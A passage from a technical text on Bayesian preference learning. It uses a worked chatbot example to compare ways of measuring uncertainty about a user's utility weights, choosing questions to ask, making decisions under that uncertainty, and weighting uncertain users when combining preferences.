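The first term measures how unsure the system is about Ana's answer. The second measures how unsure Ana herself would be, averaged over the weights she might have. For K and L, the difference is 0.96 − 0.69 = 0.27 bits. This equals the expected fall in the entropy of her weights from her answer, so the system can calculate that fall without simulating any updates.

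The table includes two more questions. In the first, M (8, 7) beats N (4, 3) by 4 points under every sample. In the second, shown in the last row, Ana compares two identical answers.

| Question | Probability of first option | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| K or L | 0.18 to 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.27 bits |
| M or N | 0.98 under every sample | 0.035 | 0 |
| K or K | 0.50 under every sample | 0.500 | 0 |

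With two options, volume removal can't exceed 0.5. It reaches that maximum whenever the mean probability is one half, so it ranks the useless third question first. Information gain also distinguishes Ben, who is indifferent between G and H, from Chloe, the new user. Ben's answer would provide 0 bits and Chloe's would provide 0.54.

In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved that a pair of identical options always maximises volume removal. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually got stuck before finding that solution. Near-identical options cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot can reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second. To learn which speed the user prefers, the method would offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. An answer would halve the range of possible preferences, but nobody can see the difference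 between those two speeds.

They compared the two forecasts on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. For each task they simulated 100 people with random weights and let each method choose from 500,000 candidate questions, using 100 sampled weight vectors at a time. Information gain learned the weights faster on every task. Depending on the task, the simulated people averaged 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers under information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Adding an "about equal" option reduced these averages to 1.1–1.7 under information gain and 2.0–2.8 under volume removal, and information gain still learned faster.

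Information gain also did better than volume removal with real people. Fifteen participants worked with the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve with a physical arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants could not tell apart. On those two tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

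The simulated comparison favours information gain somewhat, because the simulated people made mistakes in exactly the way the method assumes. Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so much of its lead over volume removal on that measure comes from volume removal's poor choice of questions. The user study doesn't depend on simulated errors, but it was small, and participants ranked the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent.

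The 2019 paper said that choosing the most informative question at each step guarantees a sequence close to the best possible one. The later journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), says that information gain has no such guarantee, because it lacks a property the proof needs when later questions depend on earlier answers. Volume removal does have one, but only for the amount of unnormalised volume removed, which is a poor measure of learning. Both papers include a stopping rule that assigns each question a penalty in bits and ends the questioning when even the best question is expected to provide less information than its penalty.

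Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) switched to information gain for these reasons in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. Their method chooses several questions at once, so that the person doesn't have to wait for a new calculation after every answer. Near-copies of the best question would each have a high information gain but together provide much less information than the sum of those gains, so the method also makes the questions in a batch differ from one another.

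In *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021) use the forecast information gain to track a system's progress. Their example is a hearing aid that learns its wearer's preferred settings, where alignment can't be measured because nobody knows the right answer. They average the information gain over the questions asked so far and call the result remaining system uncertainty. A falling value means that the system is getting better at predicting the wearer, but only if the system is looking for hard questions, because the value would also fall if it kept asking questions like M or N.

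### Uncertainty about one pair

Ana's weights are uncertain, but every sample gives M a higher utility than N. Uncertainty about a particular choice depends on how much the predicted utility difference varies across the samples. If d is the difference between the two options' feature vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights, the variance of the utility difference is dᵀΣd. For Ana, this simplifies to 0.02 × (brevity difference − depth difference)².

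For K and L the differences are 4 and −7, so the variance is 0.02 × 11² = 2.42 and the standard deviation is 1.56. K is ahead by only 0.7 on average, so K is better under some samples and L under others. For M and N both differences are 4, so the variance is 0 and the same samples leave no uncertainty about Ana's preference.

Gaps like this are common when some features have had more attention than others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. In the demonstrations, the person consistently keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to a human. The robot can then predict choices about the laptop, but its predictions are close to guesses when a choice depends on the distance to the human. An overall average would hide the difference between these two kinds of choice.

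Merker and colleagues also found that a narrow posterior could be wrong about features that the demonstrations neglected. They fit a Gaussian to Metropolis–Hastings samples, keep its mean and covariance for features that the demonstrations covered well, and set the precision to zero for neglected features. This makes every weight for the neglected features equally plausible again, so questions chosen by information gain then focus on those features. In simulations, this beat the usual approach by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

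The variance of the utility difference doesn't show whether disagreement between samples affects the prediction. For P (10, 9) and Q (0, 5), the difference is 4 + 6b, which has a standard deviation of 0.85 across Ana's samples, but every sample gives P a probability above 0.999. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* instead measures the variance of the predicted probability, using an ensemble of reward models. That variance is 0.08 for K and L and practically zero for P and Q. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a confidence set around the weights to report the largest plausible error in the prediction. Expected regret measures how much utility a wrong choice would lose, which none of these figures do.

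### A confidence score between 0 and 1

A standard deviation of 0.141 is hard to interpret on its own, so the table compares Ana's figures with those of a new user for whom every weight on brevity is equally plausible.

| Measure | New user | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each weight | 0.289 | 0.141 |
| Trace of the covariance | 0.167 | 0.040 |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.777 | 0.930 |
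| Length of average vector | 0.881 | 0.971 |
| Entropy | 0 bits | −0.77 bits |

The cosine measures are the easiest to misread. A mean cosine of 0.93 indicates less certainty than it seems to, because the mean is already 0.78 for a user who has answered nothing. It starts that high because vectors with no negative weights can't point in opposite directions.

Dividing by the prior's spread puts the figures on a common scale. Statisticians call one version posterior contraction, which *From Mice to Trains* (2026) defines as

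contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance).

The measure is 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance). It is 0 when the answers have not narrowed the distribution and approaches 1 as the posterior narrows to a single value. For Ana it is 1 − 0.02/0.083 = 0.76. Using standard deviations instead of variances would give 0.51, so a report has to state which version it uses. The same formula works for a single pair, with the variance of the utility difference in place of the variance of a weight. For M and N both variances are zero, so the ratio is undefined and the system should report certainty.

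If the prior has no simple formula, we can sample from it by running the sampler without the user's answers. *Fast approximate Bayesian inference of HIV indicators using PCA adaptive Gauss-Hermite quadrature* (2025), which fits a large statistical model of HIV data, does this for every parameter. Seven of the parameters that control the rest of the model had contractions very close to zero, which suggests that the data provided little information about them.

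The number of answers is a poor substitute for this score. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth, 2019) simulated 1,000 datasets from one model and found that contraction for the same parameter ranged from below 0.5 to nearly 1. Contraction can differ as widely between two users who have answered the same number of questions.

The score measures how much the answers reduced uncertainty, which does not always show how much uncertainty remains. Suppose Ana's prior had been narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.15, because the system already had data on what similar users like. The same final spread of 0.141 would then score only 0.11. To compare users who started from different priors, we should divide by the same reference spread for all of them. A single surprising answer can also widen the posterior, so the score can fall and even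 become negative. A system that needs a score between 0 and 1 can set negative scores to 0, but this hides the effect of the surprising answer.

### Normalisation, features and samples

If the sampled weight vectors are not normalised, uncertainty about the user's consistency increases the standard deviations, the trace and the determinant, but not the cosines. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh restrict weight vectors to a length of at most 1, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because vectors can still be shorter than 1.

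The spread of the weights also depends on how they are normalised. When Ana's weights sum to 1, brevity and depth both have a standard deviation of 0.141. If we scale the same five vectors to length 1, the standard deviations become 0.105 for brevity and 0.213 for depth, so depth seems much less certain, even though a single number still determines both weights. Changing a feature's units also changes the spread of its weight and can change the cosines. Utility differences avoid these problems as long as the system keeps each user's consistency fixed, because they depend on the weights and features together.

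The number of features affects what counts as a low standard deviation or a high mean cosine. If every set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 is equally plausible, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.289 with two features and 0.090 with ten. A standard deviation of 0.09 would therefore show real progress with two features but none with ten. The mean cosine for a new user falls as features are added, from 0.78 with two towards 0.5 with very many. If weights can be negative and all directions are equally plausible, the mean cosine is 0.

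More features also require more samples. Five samples span at most four dimensions, so with ten features the determinant is zero even after we drop a weight. The standard deviation needs fewer samples, but an estimate from five independent samples is typically off by about a third, compared with about 7% for a hundred. In a simulated decision problem, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) tested a method that uses the covariance of reward estimates to avoid risky choices. Its risk score, where lower is better, was 0.008 with the exact covariance, 0.023 with an estimate from five ensemble members and 0.052 with an estimate from three. Ignoring uncertainty gave 0.034, which was better than using the estimate from three members.

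### When the samples form two clusters

Most of these measures work best when the samples form a single cloud, as Ana's do. Two clusters can appear when the prior has several groups. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) uses such a prior to advise people on how to reverse a decision such as a loan refusal. The prior combines several Gaussians to represent subgroups that find different steps difficult.

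Suppose half of the samples for a new user, Eva, have a brevity weight near 0.9 and half near 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each cluster. The overall standard deviation is 0.40, larger than for a user who has answered nothing, so her contraction is negative (−0.9). Yet the system has learned a great deal, since it has ruled out nearly everything between the clusters. Her exact entropy is therefore low, at −2.6 bits, far below Ana's. The Gaussian shortcut gives +0.7 bits because it uses only the overall variance.

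Eva's average weight of 0.5 describes a balanced user, but she is almost certainly not one. The uncertainty about her preferences is also unusually easy to resolve. Asking her to choose between G and H would provide about 0.87 bits of information, and if she picked G, the probability of the high-brevity cluster would rise from 50% to 98%. If she then picked H when asked again, the two clusters would again be equally likely. For a user like Eva, reporting the probability, centre and spread of each cluster is more useful than combining them into one confidence score.

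## When does uncertainty change what should be chosen for a user?

Ana's five sampled weight vectors differ in how much brevity matters, but the chatbot can send her only one answer. Suppose it has three new candidates, A (brevity 1, depth 0), B (0.65, 0.65) and C (0, 0.9), which replace the earlier answers with those letters. Their features are on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10. The table shows each candidate's utility under each sample, and how much utility Ana would lose if the chatbot sent A or B when another candidate was better.

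| Weight on brevity | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Loss from sending A | Loss from sending B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A has a higher utility than C under all five samples, even though their weights range from equal to nine to one in favour of brevity. The uncertainty across these samples therefore doesn't affect the choice between A and C. Five samples can miss unlikely weights, however, and under Ana's exact posterior there is about a 6% chance that C is better than A. The choice between A and B is less clear, because A has the higher utility under three samples and B under two.

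The losses in the last two columns are regrets. For a candidate x and sampled weights w_i,

regret_i(x) = (highest utility of any candidate under w_i) − w_i·φ(x),

and the expected regret is the average over the samples. It is 0.04 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.47 for C, so the chatbot should send A. Two samples in five favour B, but by small margins.

Unlike a standard deviation, expected regret measures how much worse a particular decision is expected to be because of the uncertainty. If B had scored 0.4 on both features, A would have been best under all five samples, so A's expected regret would have been zero even with the same spread in the weights. For a new user, with every weight on brevity equally plausible, B is the best choice, with an expected regret of about 0.10.

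A narrow spread can also leave the best option unclear if the options are nearly tied. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* describes a comparison of the drug rimonabant with a placebo, using weights from a simple survey of the project team. Small changes to the weights on benefits or risks reversed the ranking of the two treatments.

### The share of samples that rank an option first

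Decision analysts often report how many samples favour each option instead of how bad a mistake would be. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes the standard method, which draws weight vectors at random, ranks the options under each one and records how often each option takes each position. The share of draws in which an option takes a given position is its rank acceptability index for that position. For first place, the index is 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C.

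The method also averages the weight vectors that rank an option first. This average is the option's central weight vector, which is (0.8, 0.2) for A and (0.55, 0.45) for B. These vectors help explain a choice to Ana, who can judge which one better matches her priorities. A third measure, the confidence factor, is the probability that an option ranks first under its own central weights. It can fall below 1 when the options' features are uncertain, as they are in medicine.

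The leading option may come first in only a small share of simulations. *Efficacy and safety of neoadjuvant chemotherapy regimens for triple-negative breast cancer* used this method without any data on preferences. When tumour response was weighed against anaemia, the leading group of treatments came first in 26% of simulations, with a confidence factor of 0.34. When anaemia was replaced with neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, a different group led with 50% and a confidence factor of 0.62.

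The share of samples in which a response ranks first doesn't measure how much worse it is in the other samples. Suppose another user's samples put weights of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 on brevity. A is better than B by only 0.05 in three of the five samples, while B is better by 0.35 in the other two. The expected regret is 0.14 for A and 0.03 for B, so the chatbot should send B although A ranks first more often. Adding a near-copy of A could also reduce A's share, because the two would split the samples, even though A would be just as good as before.

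### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

Which of these three candidates is best depends only on whether the brevity weight is below 0.28 (C), between 0.28 and 0.65 (B), or above 0.65 (A). Ana's exact posterior gives these ranges probabilities of 0.3%, 34% and 66%. Finding out whether her weight is 0.7 or 0.9 would narrow the posterior, but the chatbot would send A either way.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, base a method on equivalence regions, which are sets of weight vectors that share the same best option. In their example, a robot crosses a factory floor where an operator has marked areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits. Each weight is the extra travel time the operator would accept to respect one of these constraints. The robot repeatedly shows the operator its current path beside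 an alternative and asks which is better.

The method keeps a probability for each region of weight vectors instead of each vector. If every vector in a region favours the path the operator chose, the update multiplies the region's probability by p, the assumed chance of a correct answer. If every vector favours the other path, it multiplies the probability by 1 − p, and if some vectors favour each path, it multiplies by one half. The method then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As long as p exceeds one half for every pair, the method eventually finds the best path, though the proof gives no upper limit on the number of questions needed.

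Wilde and colleagues ran 180 trials with simulated answers, using three sets of 26 to 52 constraints that people had drawn on the plan of a real facility. After 30 questions, their method had found the right path in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. The regions varied greatly in size, so volume removal often eliminated many weights without changing which paths remained likely. In a second test, where the simulated user got 20% of answers wrong, the success rates were 42% and 20%. The results changed little when the assumed user accuracy was off by 10 percentage points. Finding every region is computationally intractable, so the method uses a sample of them.

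Equivalence regions treat two paths as completely different even if the user would barely notice the change. Wilde, Kulić and Smith addressed this a year later in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), which considers the size of the loss. They define regret as the cost of a path under certain weights divided by the cost of the best path under those weights. For each pair of sampled weight vectors, they find the best path for each vector and add two regrets, one for following the first path if the second weights are correct and one for the reverse. They multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of both vectors, then ask the user to compare the pair of paths with the highest result.

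If we use differences instead of ratios, Ana's sampled weights 0.9 and 0.5 give the highest sum. Sending B would lose 0.25 if her weight is 0.9, and sending A would lose 0.15 if it is 0.5, so the chatbot would ask her to choose between A and B. The weights 0.9 and 0.7 give a sum of zero because A is best under both.

Wilde and colleagues compared the regret method with information gain on three simulated tasks, running each 200 times with ten questions per run. In a driving task with four features, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the two methods produced equally good behaviour. In a mobile-robot task with 19 features, the two methods learned the weights equally badly. Yet the regret method had found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain still had an average excess cost of about 15% after eight. The regret method's questions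 also tended to be easier. In the driving task, simulated users answered them correctly with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain.

An estimate of a user's preference weights that leads to a good choice in one situation may lead to a bad one in another. To test this, Wilde and colleagues generated 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated drivers and moved the other car to new positions. They measured how much worse each estimate's choice was than the best one. This gap in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in the new ones, while the error in the estimate's weights had a correlation of only 0.28. But in the mobile-robot task, where each weight affected only one part of the map, neither the gap nor the weight error predicted performance on a new route. A system that will face very different decisions later may therefore have to learn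 weights that don't affect its current ones. None of these experiments used real people's answers.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose what the system should get right. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors lead to similar behaviour, such as similar rankings of the options the system will face after training. The method then chooses the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most, on average. For a question Q with possible answers q, it maximises

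the sum over q of E[P(q | Q, w) × P(q | Q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)],

where the expectations are over samples from the current posterior. The system can therefore score every question with the same samples, without running the sampler again for each possible answer. Unlike maximum regret, the method doesn't need to find the best behaviour under each weight vector, which can be slow.

Ellis and colleagues ran three experiments, each of which trained the model in one setting and used it in another. One had 15 artificial features, ten of which were distributed differently in the second setting. Another learned where to hold a feeding spoon with one robot arm and then had to use a different arm. The third learned preferences about writing from a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. They simulated people whose answers were about 95% correct and ran each experiment 50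 or 100 times. Their method beat information gain by up to 85% on measures of behaviour. But on the forum data, the version built to match rankings scored worse than another version on the ranking measure, so the obvious choice of f isn't always best. They didn't test their method against maximum regret.

### Why spread alone does not change the best choice

With N sampled weight vectors, the expected utility of an option x is

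(1/N) × [w_1·φ(x) + … + w_N·φ(x)] = w̄·φ(x), where w̄ is the average of the N vectors.

The samples affect expected utility only through their average. Ana's average is (0.7, 0.3), which gives A a utility of 0.70 and B a utility of 0.65. If her samples were 1.5 times as spread out, with weights of 1, 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4 on brevity, the average weight would still be 0.7 and A would still lead by 0.05. The expected regrets would rise to 0.07 for A and 0.12 for B, but they would still differ by 0.05.

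Expected regret and expected utility always rank options the same way, because an option's regret under a given sample is the best utility under that sample minus the option's own utility. This also explains why systems can often work with a single weight vector. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the average of the sampled value functions represents a decision maker's preferences well.

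When the system offers several options and lets Ana pick, average utility is no longer enough to choose them. Suppose a fourth answer is a near-copy of A, with brevity 0.98 and depth 0. Its average utility is 0.686, so it ranks above B. But if the chatbot can show Ana two answers, it should show A and B. Her expected utility is then 0.74 if she picks the better one, compared with 0.70 from A and its near-copy. The advantage of a varied pair grows as her plausible weights vary more.

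### How each sample is scaled

The result assumes that a utility of 0.1 means the same amount under every sample. Expected expected utility averages over the possible outcomes of a decision and then over the utility functions a person might have. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) criticizes the second average because it depends on how each function is represented, even though different representations can describe identical preferences.

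Suppose A has a utility of 1 and B has 0 in one sample, while A has 0 and B has 0.8 in another, equally likely sample. The averages are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A is the better choice. Doubling the utilities in the second sample doesn't change the ranking of A and B in that sample, but it raises B's utility there to 1.6 and its average to 0.8, so B becomes the better choice.

The usual ways of normalising weights can produce the same reversal. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses both weights that sum to 1 and weights of length 1, because both order the options the same way. This is true for a single weight vector, but the average of several can favour a different option under each convention. In the next table, B's scores rise from 0.65 to 0.69 on both features, and every average uses the same five samples.

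| How each sample is scaled | Average utility of A | Average utility of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.700 | 0.690 | A |
| Weights have length 1 | 0.884 | 0.887 | B |
| Weight on brevity is 1 | 1.000 | 1.029 | B |
| Weight on depth is 1 | 3.567 | 3.151 | A |

Leaving the weights unnormalised doesn't solve this problem, because their size then reflects how consistently Ana chooses. The choice between A and C is still safe, since no positive rescaling of the samples can reverse a preference they all share. With the original scores for B, choosing A over B is fairly safe too. For B to come out ahead, we would have to multiply the two samples that favour it by more than 2.25 and leave the other three unchanged.

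One remedy is to fix the utilities of the best and worst outcomes. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) explains the condition that Boutilier proved sufficient, together with a standard continuity assumption. All the utility functions must agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and must give those outcomes the same two values. Ana's samples meet this condition when her weights sum to 1, because an answer that scores 1 on both features is then best under every sample, with a utility of 1, and an answer that scores 0 on both is worst, with a utility of 0. With weights of length 1, the utility of the best answer would vary from 1.10 to 1.41. This is a good reason to use weights that sum to 1, if the step from the worst answer to the best matters equally under every sample. The condition fails if some samples have negative weights, because the samples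 then disagree about which answer is best.

We can measure the utility of options between the best and worst outcomes with a standard gamble, as in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012). The system asks for the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between an option and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The option's utility is then p. But these questions are harder to answer than pairwise comparisons, and people have to be able to imagine both extremes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this is realistic for machine translation, where a correct and an incorrect translation can serve as references, but not for open-ended conversation, where good answers are too varied.

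Another remedy is to measure every sample in the same good, such as money or time. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that once a suitable common unit is chosen, utilities are comparable up to a constant for each person. Such a constant doesn't affect any choice. Choosing the unit is difficult because the conclusion can depend on it. In the last two rows of the table, measuring in brevity and measuring in depth lead to opposite conclusions. The factory study by Wilde and colleagues measured everything in travel time, which is a sensible unit if a minute's delay matters equally under every plausible set of weights.

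A system can also avoid the problem by counting how many samples favour each option, since a count depends only on how each sample ranks the options. But the count leaves out how much Ana would lose from a wrong choice. The system can instead ask Ana whether she prefers A or B. Her answer bears directly on the choice and doesn't depend on how the samples are scaled.

### Penalties and worst cases

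Some systems give lower scores to options whose utility is uncertain. A simple rule scores each option by its mean utility minus λ times its standard deviation, where a larger λ means more caution. Option A has a mean utility of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.141. Option B has a utility of 0.65 under every sample, so its standard deviation is 0. The rule switches from A to B when λ exceeds about 0.35.

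*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a similar rule for training language models on human preferences, where a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to an earlier version. The cautious utility is −β log E[e^(−u/β)]. If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). As β decreases, the cautious utility moves from near the mean toward the worst case. With Ana's variance of 0.02, the rule switches from A to B when β falls below about 0.2. Because β is already part of the training set-up, nobody has to tune a separate penalty to use this rule.

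Worst-case choice uses only the least favourable sample for each option. A's lowest utility is 0.50 and B's is 0.65, so the system selects B. The result depends on how many samples the system draws. Among a thousand draws from Ana's posterior, the lowest weight on brevity would probably be near 0.2 instead of 0.5, and A would look much worse even though the system had learned nothing new about her.

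Both rules also depend on the baseline. B looks safe because its utility is the same under every sample. But if the chatbot normally sends A, it makes sense to measure each option's gain or loss relative to A. A's gain is then always 0, while B's ranges from −0.25 to +0.15. Worst-case choice selects A, and so does the standard-deviation rule for every positive λ. These rules therefore need a real default as their baseline, such as the answer Ana would otherwise get.

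Minimax regret is a worst-case rule that chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It needs no baseline because it compares options only within each sample. The largest regret is 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B, so the rule selects A. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) proves that for linear utilities, the regret of a fixed choice is a convex function of the true weights. Regret over a range of plausible weights is therefore largest at one end of the range. Over the 90% interval of Ana's exact posterior, from 0.46 to 0.94, A's largest regret is 0.19 at the lower end and B's is 0.29 at the upper end. The rule still depends on how we scale the samples, and it is unreliable if the system treats noisy answers as hard constraints.

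### When caution is justified

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues for caution with an example of two actions. The first has a slightly higher estimated reward, but its estimate is much more uncertain, so the paper considers the second more reasonable. However, if the estimates are posterior means and only average utility matters, the first action is the better choice.

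The argument for considering uncertainty is stronger when the estimates are not posterior means. Suppose a system writes 100 answers of equal quality and scores each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be about 2.5 too high, on average. If half the answers have errors ten times smaller, the top-scoring answer will almost always come from the noisier half. A posterior mean based on a good prior corrects for this by moving noisy scores closer to the average, but many reward models are trained without this correction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore proposes choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate.

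A penalty also makes sense when large losses are disproportionately bad. An unhelpfully short answer wastes a few seconds of Ana's time, but an abrupt reply to a client in her name could harm her much more than the model's utility scale reflects. If we can estimate that harm, including it in the utility function would be better than adding a penalty. Worst-case choice suits severe, irreversible harms for which nobody trusts the probabilities, but it is hard to justify for everyday choices about style.

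Even if Ana's posterior is right, sending B instead of A out of caution loses 0.05 of utility per message on average. The loss can be larger if the uncertainty is poorly estimated, as it was with the three-member ensemble described earlier. Caution can also keep a system from trying the uncertain options it needs to learn about, so *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty while its algorithm is still collecting comparisons. The bonus is suitable for trial answers that Ana will judge, but not for replies sent on her behalf.

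### How uncertainty lowers a predicted preference

Uncertainty about the weights does change the predicted probability of a choice. Suppose the difference in utility between two options, d, has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s². The probability that the person picks the first option is the average of σ(d) over that distribution, which has no simple formula. But the logistic curve is close to a rescaled normal curve,

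σ(d) ≈ Φ(d√(π/8)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below z. The factor √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero.

The average of Φ(d√(π/8)) is the probability that Z − d√(π/8) is negative. That quantity is Gaussian too, with mean −m√(π/8) and variance 1 + πs²/8, so the probability is Φ(m√(π/8) / √(1 + πs²/8)). Converting back to the logistic curve gives

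P(first option) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

If m = 1 and there is no uncertainty, the probability is 0.73. If s² = 4 instead, the square root is about 1.60 and the probability falls to 0.65. For K and L, the earlier pair of answers whose utility difference had a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 2.42, the approximation gives 0.62. This is close to the 0.61 from averaging over the five samples, while the mean difference alone gives 0.67.

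This correction is always appropriate for predicting what someone will choose, since leaving it out makes the predictions overconfident. It moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so it can't reverse the predicted winner of a pair. It can reverse a ranking if the system scores every option by its probability of beating the same reference answer. An option whose expected utility is 1 above the reference's, with a variance of 4, scores 0.65, while one that is 0.8 above with no uncertainty scores 0.69 and ranks higher despite its lower expected utility. A system that ranks options this way penalises uncertainty, perhaps without its designers intending it.

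### Asking or leaving the choice to the user

Expected regret is also the most a question can add to expected utility. If Ana said without error whether she preferred A or B, the chatbot could always send the better one, and her expected utility would rise from 0.70 to 0.74, a gain equal to A's expected regret. But her answers are noisy. If she is as consistent as the model assumed for her first three comparisons, the gain is only about 0.018, because the chatbot would sometimes switch to B when A was better. It should ask only if the interruption lowers her utility by less than that. For a new user, the limit is about 0.10, so a question is more likely to be worthwhile.

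Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, use a rule that needs neither a prior nor a posterior. They sample many weight vectors and count how many of the user's answers each one contradicts. They keep the vectors with the fewest contradictions, or within a chosen margin of the fewest, and ask questions until one option is best under every vector kept. This is fast and tolerates some wrong answers. With no margin, Ana's first three comparisons would leave the weights between 0.6 and 0.8. A is best in most of that range, but B is best below 0.65, so the system would ask her another question. A stopping rule based on regret would avoid that question, because sending A could lose at most 0.05 anywhere in the range.

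The chatbot can also decline to choose, and that option needs its own utility. If leaving Ana to write the reply herself is worth 0.60 on the same scale, the chatbot should send A despite its uncertainty. If a reply to a client is so delicate that her own version is worth 0.80, the chatbot should leave the reply to her, even if her weight on brevity were known to be exactly 0.7.

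## How much say should an uncertain user have when several people's utilities are combined?

The chatbot now has to send Ana and Ben the same weekly summary, and it must choose between a short draft and a long one. For each reader, it estimates the utility of the short draft minus that of the long one. Ana's difference is +0.4, with a variance of 0.25. Ben has answered only a few questions this time, and his difference is −0.6, with a variance of 1. Ben seems to care more about the choice than Ana does, but the chatbot's estimate for him is less certain.

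Assume for now that a point of utility means the same for both of them. The combined difference is

(v_Ana × 0.4 − v_Ben × 0.6) / (v_Ana + v_Ben),

where v is a person's voting weight, meaning how much that person counts in the decision. The chatbot sends the short draft if the result is positive. The table compares three ways to set the voting weights.

| Voting weight | Ana's share | Ben's share | Combined difference | Draft sent |
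|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | −0.10 | Long |
| Confidence score | 64% | 36% | +0.04 | Short |
| Precision | 80% | 20% | +0.20 | Short |

Precision is one divided by the variance, so Ana's is 4 and Ben's is 1. The confidence score is the contraction described earlier. With a starting variance of 2 for both people, it is 0.875 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. If the starting variance were 5, their scores would be 0.95 and 0.80, the combined difference would be −0.06, and the chatbot would send the long draft. The choice switches at a starting variance of 2.5, even though the starting variance has nothing to do with what either person wants.

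Precision has no upper limit, unlike a confidence score, which can't exceed 1. Once a user's answers outweigh the prior, ten times as many similar answers give roughly ten times the precision, so weighting users by precision gives them influence roughly in proportion to the number of questions they have answered.

Weighting people's votes by uncertainty can also make a group's preferences cyclic, so that it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The variance of a utility difference depends on the pair of options, so a person's voting weight changes from one pair to the next. Suppose the chatbot has precise estimates of Ana's views on drafts X and Y but not on Z, which has a feature she was never asked about. Its estimates of Ben's views are moderately precise for all three.

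| Pair | Ana's difference (variance) | Ben's difference (variance) | Precision-weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X minus Y | +1.0 (0.10) | −1.0 (0.50) | +0.67 |
| Y minus Z | −0.5 (2.05) | +0.5 (0.50) | +0.30 |
| X minus Z | +0.5 (2.05) | −0.5 (0.50) | −0.30 |

The group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although neither person's own preferences are circular. Equal weights would give a three-way tie. A system that must use precision weighting can avoid the cycle by giving each person one weight for all the options.

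### Two readings of one quantity, or two people's interests

Precision weighting comes from the theory of measurement. If +0.4 and −0.6 were readings of the same quantity from two instruments with independent errors, weighting them 80% and 20% would produce an average with a variance of 0.20, the lowest that any weights can achieve. Equal weights would produce a variance of 0.31.

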